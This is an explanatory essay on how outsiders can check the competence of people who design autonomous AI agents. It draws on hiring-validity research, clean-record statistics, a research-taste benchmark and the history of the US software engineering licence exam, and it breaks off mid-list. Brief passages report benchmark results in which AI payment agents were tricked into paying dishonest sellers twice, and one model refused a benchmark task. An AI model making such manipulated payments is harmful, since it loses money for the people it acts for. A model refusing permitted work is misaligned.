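# Verifying the competence of people who design high-stakes autonomous AI systems

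## What it means to verify competence

Verifying competence means that outsiders collect evidence that the people responsible for a piece of work can do it properly. Medicine and law have long done this with exams, licences and disciplinary bodies. There is no settled equivalent for people who design high-stakes autonomous AI systems. These systems are software that takes consequential actions, such as trades, payments or commands to industrial equipment, without a person approving each one. Their designers are the people with a real say in how they work, how they are tested or how they are deployed. Designers may work for the company that built the software or the one that runs it.

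Suppose a maker offers a firm an AI agent that will pay the firm's suppliers and move cash between its accounts. The demonstration goes well, but the maker declines to show the code, the agent's instructions or the internal test results because it considers them trade secrets. What could the firm check?

Banks often have to judge whether a supplier is competent. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued by the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies, advises a bank to examine a supplier's experience with the same activity, the qualifications of its key staff, its handling of incidents and complaints, and the results of any independent tests. Past dealings with the supplier are not enough, because the check has to fit the specific activity. If the supplier withholds information, the agencies advise the bank to record what it could not learn and then find other evidence,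 add controls or consider another supplier.

In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the same agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data and methodology secret, but they still consider it sound practice for the bank to validate the product and monitor its results. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving, so the guidance does not cover the firm's payment agent. One of the three agencies, the OCC, which supervises national banks, has announced a joint request for information on how banks use such systems.

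The firm can also test the agent without seeing inside it. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 AI models small budgets of real digital currency to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest, and checked every payment against the seller's quote. Three models passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks. Nine fell for a trap at least once, and when a seller asked for a second payment for data already delivered, the models paid in 52 of 108 cases. The company behind the benchmark also runs the gateway that carried the tests, and it scored only one run per task, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. A buyer could still copy the method before signing anything, but it can't be used to check whether the agent's makers would notice a fault next month and know how to fix it.

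### Competence, licences and certificates

Competence is the ability to do a given job to the required standard in the conditions where the job will be done. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons* (2026), the international standard for organisations that certify people, similarly defines it as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. Knowledge is only part of competence. Someone can know from a textbook how payment systems fail and still design a bad one. Reputation is even further from competence, because it consists of other people's opinions, which may have little basis.

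A licence is the legal permission a person must get from a government agency before practising a profession, as Neric describes it for the American College of Sports Medicine. A certificate is a statement by some body that a person passed its test or course, and it has no legal force of its own. Official names do not always follow this distinction. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) warns that some US occupations have a "certification" that people must hold before they may offer the service, which makes it a licence. A reader can tell the two apart by checking whether someone may legally work without the document.

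Certificates also differ in what they cover. Under the ISO/IEC standard, a person's certificate has a scope, the specific jobs or roles the holder can perform competently. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists AI schemes from the engineering association IEEE and the German testing company TÜV SÜD that certify individuals, and one from CertX that certifies AI applications, so a logo on a supplier's website could refer to a certified person or a certified application.

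Some certificates may measure little beyond knowledge. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (2026) reports that all three of its learners passed Nvidia's professional exam in agentic AI after preparing with a single knowledge base. Three people are too few to establish a pass rate, and their earlier experience may have helped them. But if study material alone is enough to pass, the exam is weak evidence that a person has ever kept an agent running safely.

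### Person, team, company, system

An outsider can check a person, a team, a company or a system. A good result for one does not guarantee a good result for the others, but people can easily assume it does, and suppliers have strong reasons to encourage that assumption.

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) divides a person's competence in safety engineering (finding out how a system could cause harm and preventing it) into domain knowledge, command of the relevant standards, operational experience, understanding of the context, and judgement. He argues that no single professional is strongest in all five, so teams have to combine people with different strengths. The framework is theoretical and he offers no measurements for it, but his conclusion about teams seems right. A certified engineer on the staff may know the standards well but have hardly seen a system fail in service. Conversely,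 a team's success doesn't show which of its members could repeat it.

A good team does not guarantee a good company either. The company decides who works on what, how much time testing gets, and whether an engineer's warning can stop a release. The people who built the product it is known for may also have left. This is presumably why the bank regulators ask about succession planning for key staff and how a supplier escalates problems.

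A company's good system also doesn't show that its next one will be good. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, two Anthropic models each faced the repeat-charge trap nine times. Claude Opus 5.5 never paid, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every time. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue on general grounds that a finding should apply to a defined version and use of a defined service, and never to a developer, model family or brand.

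Even for the same system, a result from one setting may not hold in another. Siddique gives the example of a humanoid robot that moves its arm unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of an elderly person with dementia, who may not react to a warning signal.

An agent's good performance is also weak evidence of its designer's competence, because it may come mostly from a model that someone else built. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

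### What a passed test is worth

The evidence on offer comes in five main kinds:

- past work
- exams
- assessed practice, in which a qualified person judges real work against a standard
- the handling of failures
- inspection of the method itself

The evidence used to verify competence can mislead. Colleagues or AI tools may have contributed more to past work than the person who presents it, and a clean track record is often too short to prove much. Exams tend to test whatever is easy to ask about. Assessments of practice are only as good as the assessor, records of failures include only what somebody disclosed, and inspection requires access that the system's owner may refuse.

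The property that matters in all five is validity, or how well a test or other sign predicts performance on the job. A test can be fair, strict and well run and still have little validity. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one task was to find the combined market value of two companies. All 12 models bought the same four items and passed, so the task could not separate good buyers from bad ones. Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks about staying within a budget, but only 7 of the 26 that involved dishonest sellers. A firm that tested it only on ordinary purchases would have approved it.

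Establishing that an assessment is valid takes work, and certificates are often issued before that work is done. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), from the European policy institute Interface, advises against certifying AI literacy for now, because certificates without a validated measure behind them could turn into box-ticking and encourage untested courses. AI literacy is a much lower bar than the ability to design an autonomous payment system, yet there is still no agreed way to measure it.

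How far to trust a pass also depends on what share of the people taking the test are competent. If 30 of 100 applicants for a design job are competent, a test that passes 80% of the competent applicants and 20% of the rest will pass 24 competent applicants and 14 others.

| | Competent | Not competent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Pass | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Fail | 6 | 56 | 62 |

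Of the 38 who pass, 24 are competent, or about 63%. The test is useful, since only 30% of all applicants are competent. But more than a third of those who pass cannot do the job, even though the test looks 80% accurate.

The result depends on the base rate, which is the share of competent people in the original pool. If only 10 of the 100 applicants were competent, the same test would pass 8 of them and 18 of the others, so about 31% of those who passed would be competent. Nobody seems to know the base rate for designers of autonomous AI systems, but it could easily be low in a young field that is hiring fast.

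The same arithmetic shows that reducing wrong passes helps more than reducing wrong failures. With the original 30 competent applicants, a test that passed all of them but still passed 20% of the rest would raise the share of passers who are competent only from 63% to 68%. Cutting the wrong passes from 20% to 5% would raise it to 87%. Adding a second test with the original pass rates would do just as well if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, but two written exams on the same textbook would probably pass the same incompetent people. Retakes lower the figure. If everyone may sit the test three times and each attempt is independent, it falls to about 47%, so a buyer has good reason to ask how many attempts a certificate allows.

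### Who does the checking

An independent assessor of a system or its makers does not depend on those makers for pay, promotion or approval. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) use a common three-way scale in *Going pro?*. In first-party assurance, a company assesses itself. In second-party assurance, the assessor has a contract with the company under review. In third-party assurance, the assessor has no such contract, for instance because a government appointed it. They add that the line between second and third party is often unclear in practice. An auditor hired by the maker of the payment agent would be second-party. The buying firm's own trial doesn't fit the scale well, but the firm does not depend on the maker for income and has good reason to look for faults.

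Evaluators' ties to AI companies are not only financial. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies, and that the two groups often share social networks and ways of thinking about risk. They want institutions to expect and manage bias, as forensic science has learned to do, rather than assume that credentials or a separate organisation will prevent it.

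An independent assessor is not necessarily a capable one. Bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for criticism of a model by people with enough expertise, enough independence and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. Expertise and independence are hard to combine when a system is secret, because the people who understand it best are usually the ones who built it.

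### Why AI designers are hard to check

Serious failures are rare for any one system, so it is hard to tell a careful designer from a lucky one. An agent built by either could make payments for a year without a disaster. Siddique adds that gaps in a safety analysis may be discovered only through incidents, often years after the design decisions, and that companies tend to keep their incident databases closed because of liability and intellectual property.

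Companies are secretive about more than incidents. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 240 safety-related points across 30 agents and found none for 135 of them. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than its underlying model. When the researchers invited the companies to correct the entries, four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

The available evidence also goes out of date quickly. Of those 30 agents, 24 were released or received a major update in 2024 or 2025. Kalkar and colleagues say that an updated version needs a new review, and an exam syllabus based on last year's systems presumably also goes out of date.

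Verifying competence also requires deciding what a competent designer ought to know. Siddique observes that five experienced engineers who analyse the same system will draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how small failures combine into an accident), and he regards this as legitimate disagreement. People who check AI systems for a living have not settled what they themselves ought to know. The 15 practitioners and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that assurance work needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed on how, and how far, to apply these. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* sets out the UK government's plan for a consortium to help develop a skills framework. The consortium's programme, in BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, still lists whether to use certification or registration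 as a question to explore.

As of early December 2026, no general licence for AI designers appears to be in force anywhere, though Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, and the US engineers' society NSPE have called for one. Some narrow duties exist, such as the registration of people who design trading algorithms at US securities firms. Newer AI laws mostly do not regulate individual designers. Kalkar and colleagues' survey of US legislation, current to October 2026, includes rules and proposals for auditors, large developers and AI systems, but none that would license the people who design those systems.

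California comes closest. From 2029, auditors must register before auditing AI controls for compliance with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, carried out by competent auditors. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that no such profession exists.

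The European Union's AI Act at first required companies that provide or deploy AI systems to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

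## Judging a designer by past work when AI writes the code

There is no licence to ask for, so a client will usually judge a designer by past work. The firm considering the payment agent might look through its maker's published code, ask how many years the lead engineer has spent on payment software, and ask whether any of the maker's agents has ever sent money to the wrong place. Employers ask job applicants similar questions, and industrial psychologists have spent decades comparing the answers with applicants' later job performance.

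### What predicts performance in a job

Psychologists express the result as a validity coefficient, the correlation between applicants' scores on a selection method and their job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A coefficient of 0 means the method doesn't predict performance, and 1 means it predicts it perfectly. With a coefficient of 0.4, applicants who score one standard deviation above average (higher than about 84% of applicants) will on average perform 0.4 standard deviations above average.

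For more than two decades, the usual reference on personnel selection was a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reworked the figures in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and found most of them too high. The numbers below come from their 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

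| Method | 1998 | 2022 | Low end, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. The last column gives the value that a method should exceed in nine workplaces out of ten. Results vary widely between workplaces, and Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the figure for structured interviews as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24. They suspect some of the variation comes from employers who take shortcuts in designing the method.

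If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 64 of every 100 people who do better than average in a structured interview will also do better than average in the job. For years of experience the number is 52, and chance alone would give 50. The imaginary test in the previous section, which looked 80% accurate, has a correlation of about 0.57 with performance. That is stronger than the correlation for either interviews or experience, so thinking of either method as "80% accurate" overestimates it.

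An employer's gain from a cost-free selection method is proportional to the method's validity coefficient, so a method at 0.40 is worth twice as much as one at 0.20. People often square the coefficient, which makes the first method look four times as good as the second and turns 0.42 into a discouraging "18% of the variance". Oh and Le advise against squaring in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*.

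Several of the figures fell because earlier researchers had applied one correction too widely. A study can compare scores with performance only for people who got the job. If the employer hired on the test, everyone in the study scored well, and the correlation is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Researchers call this range restriction and adjust the figure upward for it. But about 80% of the studies tested existing staff, whom the employer had almost always chosen on some other basis, so their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores would. In a 1994 analysis of structured interviews, the observed correlation was 0.28. Adjusting for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.37, and adjusting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues kept the first adjustment, dropped the second because it had no sound basis, and averaged the result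 with a newer analysis.

The figures for work samples and experience fell for other reasons. The old work-sample figure came from a 1974 review, which the reanalysis replaced with a 2005 analysis of 54 studies. The old experience figure was based on how long people had been in their current job. Employers choosing between applicants need to know about experience before hiring, which barely predicts performance afterwards.

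Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking "flawed and misleading", partly because a gap between two methods may only reflect different amounts of range restriction. A 2023 commentary, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, objects that most of the new estimates are basically uncorrected. Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that it favours correcting wherever the necessary information exists, but that studies often don't report how the employer chose the staff. It had also tried the strongest indirect restriction it thought plausible, which raised the estimates by 0.02 on average and 0.04 at most. The order of the top few methods is probably unreliable, but the low position of experience is safer, since even the 1998 summary put it well below everything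 else in the table.

These coefficients mostly describe how well a method predicts a supervisor's opinion, though some of the work-sample studies used objective measures of performance. Supervisors disagree with one another and may weigh different things. A rating after a year is also likely to reflect speed, helpfulness and visible output, and it won't reflect a design fault that costs money in the third year. The reanalysis covers jobs in general and gives no figure for people who design AI agents.

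The 0.33 figure for work-sample tests does not apply to portfolios, so it is not a reason for a client to treat a portfolio as strong evidence. An assessor sets the task in a work-sample test and either watches the work or scores the result. With a portfolio, the applicant chooses what to show, and the reader has to guess how much help the applicant had.

A record of past work does have one advantage over a test, because only the record can show how a designer works day to day. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which people reach when they try hard for a short time, from typical performance over a long period. In US Army research in the 1980s, soldiers carried out set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, while a trained observer ticked off the steps. Most people will do their best under those conditions. The buyer of a payment agent also needs to know whether its designer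 still reads the error logs in the ninth month, when nobody is watching.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has made *n* payments without a failure, and each payment has the same unknown chance *p* of failing. The chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

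An agent that has made 300 payments without a mistake could still have a failure rate as high as 1%, because an agent with that rate would get through 300 payments without a mistake about one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free payments. A firm that makes 40 payments every working day needs three years to make that many, and a single failure during that time raises the requirement to about 47,000.

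Real records rarely meet this rule's conditions. Each run must have the same chance of failing, and the runs must be independent. Paying the same 25 suppliers monthly for a year is closer to 25 tests than to 300. Somebody also has to notice every failure, and a payment to the wrong account may go unnoticed for months. The runs must also resemble future use. An agent that has dealt only with honest sellers has no record with dishonest ones, so a buyer learns more from staging a few frauds than from another thousand ordinary invoices.

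The supplier can also choose the unit that makes its failure rate look lower. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper on engineering with AI agents, points out that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish only about 36% of its 20-step tasks, if the steps are independent. By the same logic, a record of 300 clean 20-step tasks is also a record of 6,000 clean steps, so the supplier can truthfully report a failure rate below 1% per task or below 0.05% per step.

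Strictly, any change to the system resets the count of clean runs, because the earlier runs were of a different system. This can happen without anyone touching the agent's own code. Alenezi notes that the provider may update the underlying model, the inputs may drift away from those the model learned from, and the right response to the same input may change. Starting again from zero is too harsh for a change as small as a new label on a button, but deciding which changes are harmless takes someone who understands the system, and the clean record doesn't help with that decision.

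Past work is much weaker evidence about a designer than about a system, because a designer builds so few systems. For someone who has delivered ten systems with no serious failure, the 3/*n* approximation is rough, and the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 26% per system. An excellent designer and one whose systems fail seriously a quarter of the time could both have that record.

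### Trading records and the number of attempts

A trading system produces a profit or loss figure every day, which looks like much richer evidence. The usual summary is the annual Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe asset such as government bills, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats the safe asset by an average of 5% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a ratio of 0.5.

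To tell skill from luck, analysts use the t-statistic, the number of standard errors by which the average return lies above zero. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so the t-statistic is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the years. By convention, a value of 2 counts as reasonable evidence of skill, since a strategy with no skill reaches it only about 2% of the time. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 takes 16 years to reach 2, one with a ratio of 1 takes four, and one with a ratio of 2 takes one. Using daily returns doesn't reduce the number of years needed, because each day's return is much noisier relative to its average. Even after 16 years, a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would still fall short of 2 about half the time.

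The formula assumes that returns are independent and that their distribution stays the same. Some strategies, such as selling earthquake insurance, earn a little almost every month and lose a great deal once in a decade. Their Sharpe ratios are very high until the loss occurs.

A client also needs to know how many strategies the seller tried. If a seller tries 1,024 strategies with no skill, each equally likely to make or lose money in any year, then on average one of them will make money ten years in a row. Its record will look extraordinary if the client sees only that one. About 23 of the 1,024 would also have a t-statistic above 2 by luck. To keep the risk of any false alarm among them to 5%, the client would have to require a t-statistic of about 3.9, which a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 takes around 60 years to reach.

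A portfolio can leave out failures. Three working agents are stronger evidence of competence if the designer built only three than if the designer built forty and dropped the rest, and coding agents have made it easy to build that many.

### Portfolios when AI does the typing

Good code in a designer's past work is now weaker evidence that they can write good code, because an AI tool may have written most of it. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) cites surveys in which 84% of developers reported using AI tools in 2025, up from 76% in 2024, even as their trust in the output fell. The review concludes that universities can no longer treat writing code as the main proxy for competence.

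The amount of code in a portfolio is now almost useless for judging a designer. Tidy structure, thorough tests and clear documentation used to be good signs of care because they took effort, but a coding agent will produce all three on request.

A finished system shows what a designer and a particular AI model achieved together, on a task that may have been easy for the model. This seems to be some evidence of competence, since designers will use AI tools in the job. But the designer's own contribution matters most when the model gets something wrong. In his position paper, Alenezi argues, without measurements, that the scarce skill is the judgement to write a specification precise enough for an agent to carry out, and then to notice output that is plausible but wrong. If he is right, the useful evidence is what a designer specified, rejected and checked, and most portfolios contain none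 of that.

### Asking the designer to explain the work

A client can learn some of this by talking to the designer. If the client reads three systems closely and asks about them, instead of skimming thirty, candidates gain nothing from having a larger portfolio, though they will still offer their best three. The client learns most from the answers to the questions. This questioning resembles the methods at the top of the hiring table, provided the client asks every candidate comparable questions and scores the answers. A recorded presentation is weaker evidence because the designer can rehearse it from a script that an AI wrote.

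A diligent candidate could also learn to explain a system that a model designed, so a good explanation doesn't prove that the candidate came up with the design. This matters less than it might seem for a payment agent, because the client mainly wants someone who knows how the system works and where it will break.

### Could a test isolate the designer's choices?

Another approach is to give everyone the same AI programmer and see who directs it best. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this to compare AI models with human experts on one part of "research taste", designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them.

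The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model under test plays the Researcher, who describes experiments in words and may not write or run experiment code. A fixed Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment and returns a report without advice or interpretation. It is not told whether the Researcher is human. If the description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed instead of filling the gap. Separate AI monitors reject instructions that dictate the code or leave research decisions to the Coder. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and the final score comes from a test set that the Researcher never sees.

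Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is a compute multiplier, which is 2 if a model needs 10 processor hours to reach a score that took the expert 20. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for an expert.

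When every candidate directs the same AI programmer, coding skill and better tools can't explain a difference in scores. The set-up also leaves a complete log of what each person asked for and when. In such logs, Jaffe and Sherburn saw that the people behind the strongest human runs began by measuring how much results varied from one run to the next, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. An assessor would learn more about a candidate from whether they check for this variation than from the final score.

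The first obstacle is noise. Opus 5.5 refused one task and made six attempts at each of the other seven, and its interval was still that wide, mostly because results differ so much between tasks. An expert worked a median of 67 hours per attempt, so 42 attempts by one person would take about 70 working weeks and cost about $383,000. Unlike a model, a person who repeats a task also remembers it. A shorter test might be enough for some purposes, since the models ranked almost the same with 5 processor hours as with 40 (a rank correlation of 0.94). But those models ranged from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, and two professional engineers will be much closer in ability.

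Cheating would also be easy. A candidate working at home could give the task to Opus 5.5, which beats the best experts for a few hundred dollars, and supervising 67 hours of work to prevent this is expensive. Allowing AI would be closer to real conditions, but much of the score would then reflect the model's ability rather than the candidate's.

Each task also comes with a fast, reliable score to improve, whereas the designer of a payment agent has to decide what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. TasteVal does not measure the choice of problem. Its tasks are secret, to keep solutions out of training data, so a client could not check whether they are relevant. TasteVal used people only as a comparison for models, and there is no evidence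 yet on whether a person's score predicts performance in any job.

An assessor could set a work-sample test by giving each candidate the same coding agent, a small budget and a day to specify a payment agent. The assessor would then run the resulting payment agent against duplicate invoices, a dishonest seller and a bank connection that drops halfway through a transfer. Assessors would need to check the results against candidates' later performance before relying on a pass mark.

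### What a useful work record contains

A portfolio would be better evidence if it recorded decisions as well as products. For each system, a record that an outsider could attribute to one person would need:

- the version and dates, what the system could do without approval, and the limits on it
- the decisions this person made, with the options they turned down and their reasons, in notes from the time
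- who or what produced the code, including which AI models, and who reviewed it
- all the test results, including the bad ones, and the versions that never shipped
- the number of runs in service, what counted as a run, when the system changed and what went wrong
- someone who can confirm the account and whose pay does not depend on it

A project's test results and abandoned versions show how many attempts came before a success, and the dates of changes show when the count of runs without failure has to restart. Notes should be written at the time and dated by a system the designer cannot edit, because a coding agent can write a convincing history of careful decisions in a few minutes. The assessor can pick one decision, change a condition and ask what the designer would have done instead. A designer who only approved the model's proposals will probably struggle to answer.

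Many honest people could not produce such a record. Employers own the code and test results, and a designer who gives them to a prospective client may be breaking a contract. Companies close, and former managers refuse to confirm more than dates of employment. Teams make decisions in meetings without minutes, and an engineer who talked everyone out of a bad idea leaves no trace of it in the code. Recording who made each decision helps show what each team member contributed, at least on future projects. An employer could also confirm a person's role and the scale of a system without releasing code, though it has little reason to do so for someone who is leaving.

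Requiring a record of past work can favour less competent applicants. Among the 100 applicants in the previous section's example, 63% of those who passed were competent. If half of the competent applicants drop out because they won't reveal their former employers' secrets, and everyone else stays in, the share falls to 46%. A client can avoid this by not counting a missing record against applicants and offering them a supervised task instead. The task costs more and shows only how they work under supervision.

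## The US licensing exam for software engineers and its lessons for AI

Work records can reveal a former employer's secrets, but candidates can take an exam without doing so. US states have long examined engineers before licensing them, and from 2013 to 2019 there was also an exam for software engineers, though hardly anyone took it. The reasons for the low turnout matter now that some lawyers and engineers want a licence for people who build AI.

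### How an American engineer gets a licence

A professional engineer, or PE, holds a licence from a state engineering board. Candidates usually need to earn an accredited engineering degree and pass the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which many take in their last year at university. According to IEEE's *PE Certification Your Guide to Licensure* (2025), they typically work for four years under a licensed engineer and then take a second exam, Principles and Practice of Engineering, in their own discipline. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) runs both exams for the state boards, which set their own rules on education and experience.

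The exams mostly test knowledge. The four years of work come closer to assessing practice, since an experienced engineer sees what the candidate does and can vouch for it. Many licences also have to be renewed. According to the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Why Become a Licensed Engineer?*, engineers in Florida renew theirs every two years and complete 18 hours of continuing education each time.

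A board can fine engineers or take away their licences, for instance if they accept work beyond their competence. It needs that power because most states license people only as a "Professional Engineer", without naming a discipline. An engineer who passed the civil exam could legally take on an electrical job, and has to judge honestly whether they are competent to do it.

An engineer who puts a personal seal on the final version of a design takes responsibility for all of it, including the parts other people worked on. Sharma gives the example of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where a walkway collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change, assuming that the colleague in charge of that part would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own share of the work. A committee of the American Society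 of Civil Engineers disagreed, holding that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for every element of it.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who led a task force on licensing for the computing society ACM, explain in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM) that only the person who authorises a design for submission to the state needs a licence. One engineer's seal can therefore cover the work of hundreds of people.

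### Why most engineers work without one

Most American engineers never need a licence, because of the industrial exemption. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Engineering Practice Act* exempts a company's full-time employees, and others under its direct control, when they design, make or service the company's own products, including computer software. The exemption doesn't cover people who offer engineering services to the public. In Texas Board of Professional Engineers' *EAOR #34, Policy Advisory Request Regarding the Industry Exemption* (2014), the board told consultancies that a licensed engineer must do or supervise their work and seal the final version, even when the client is an exempt manufacturer.

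A Texas company's own designers need no licence to design a payment agent that the company sells, but an outside consultant who designed the same agent for a client might need one if the state licensing board counted the job as engineering.

The share of engineers with a licence varies a lot between disciplines. Knight and Leveson found that in 2001 about 40% of civil engineers were licensed, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. Civil engineers often design roads and buildings whose plans go to a state agency for approval, while many electrical engineers design products for an employer.

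According to *Professional Licensing Exemptions* by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), 53 US states and territories have some form of licensing exemption. NSPE wants to abolish them all, and its *Licensure Exemptions* argues that someone in the chain of decisions should have a duty to safety that overrides everything else. A policy group at ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, supported the exemption but offered to reconsider if most licensing boards made it easier to use one state's licence in another.

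The same Texas act lets the board require by rule that a licensed engineer design and seal certain manufactured products that the public uses, if public safety makes this necessary. On a plain reading, the board might be able to apply that power to some AI products without a new law, despite the state's exemption.

### The software exam

In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. Until 2006 they could qualify on experience alone. After that they had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering, because there was no software engineering exam.

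According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), four organisations were behind the exam: the Texas board, NSPE itself and two parts of IEEE (its Computer Society and IEEE-USA). They began working with NCEES in 2007 to promote software licensing. NCEES approved the exam's development in 2009 and planned to survey practising software engineers on which areas of knowledge mattered most for protecting the public. A volunteer committee then developed the exam.

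Twelve people took the exam when it was first offered in April 2013, and six passed, the committee's chair reported in Communications of the ACM. Over the first five annual sittings, 81 people took it, or about 16 a year. Another 19 registered for April 2018, according to NCEES, although NSPE lists 17 approved candidates.

NCEES requires a committee to review any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. The committee reviewed the software exam in January 2018, considered whether the number of candidates was likely to grow, and recommended ending the exam. The NCEES board agreed in February, and the last sitting was in April 2019.

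The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Texas Principles and Practice of Engineering Examination by Discipline* gives the state's results for that month. These are some of them:

| Exam | Scheduled | Passed | Failed | No show or no grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 1,230 | 664 | 497 | 69 |
| Electrical: power | 256 | 118 | 115 | 23 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 20 | 7 | 12 | 1 |
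| Electrical: electronics | 14 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Software | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

### Why so few people took it

Demand for the software exam was low, but low numbers alone did not have to end it. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, below the threshold of 50. The exam for agricultural and biological engineers had 37, also below the threshold, and it was still running in 2019.

Part of the problem was the Fundamentals exam, which candidates had to pass first. At the time, engineers in every discipline answered the same 120 of its 180 multiple-choice questions in the morning, on subjects such as chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Software engineers then took the electrical engineers' afternoon paper. Many computer science graduates had never studied these subjects. Tim Miller, director of exam services at NCEES, told NSPE that people with software degrees who skipped the Fundamentals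 exam would probably not take the later one either.

The stronger explanation is that hardly any software engineers needed the licence. Miller also said it was hard to attract candidates if the state boards weren't regulating the profession. The exam committee's chair wrote that licensing was already mandatory for "certain software engineers" in 40 states. But the chair added that nobody had settled which systems the laws covered, and that only a very small percentage of software professionals would need a licence.

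The Texas figures fit this explanation. Power and electronics are both branches of electrical engineering with well-established textbooks, yet 256 people signed up for the power exam and only 14 for electronics. Power engineers often design installations for buildings and sites that need a sealed plan, while electronics engineers mostly design products for exempt employers. These figures cover only one sitting in one state, and Texas may simply have more power engineers than electronics engineers. But NCEES had earlier dropped its aeronautical exam too, even though that field has an agreed body of knowledge.

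Software engineering lacked an agreed body of knowledge, at least for dangerous systems. Knight and Leveson pointed out that an IEEE committee trying to write down what every software engineer should know had deliberately left out the special knowledge that safety-critical software requires. This gap may have made states less likely to require the licensing exam, because a state has little reason to force people to take an exam if experts can't agree on what should be in it. The gap didn't stop anyone from writing an exam, and it probably didn't put off many candidates.

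NCEES closed the exam because too few people took it, so the closure is not evidence about whether people who passed were better at the job.

### The case for licensing AI engineers

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that regulators and customers can't see inside AI systems well enough to tell good ones from bad, and that companies are under pressure to release products quickly. Sharma concludes that the law should make engineers personally responsible, because they have both the knowledge and the opportunity to prevent harm. Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers built during the COVID-19 pandemic. One review of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course found none fit for clinical use, and studies found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested such tools. Hospitals were already using some of these.

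The proposal has four main parts:

- a mandatory licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products, from a federal body that sets the educational and other requirements
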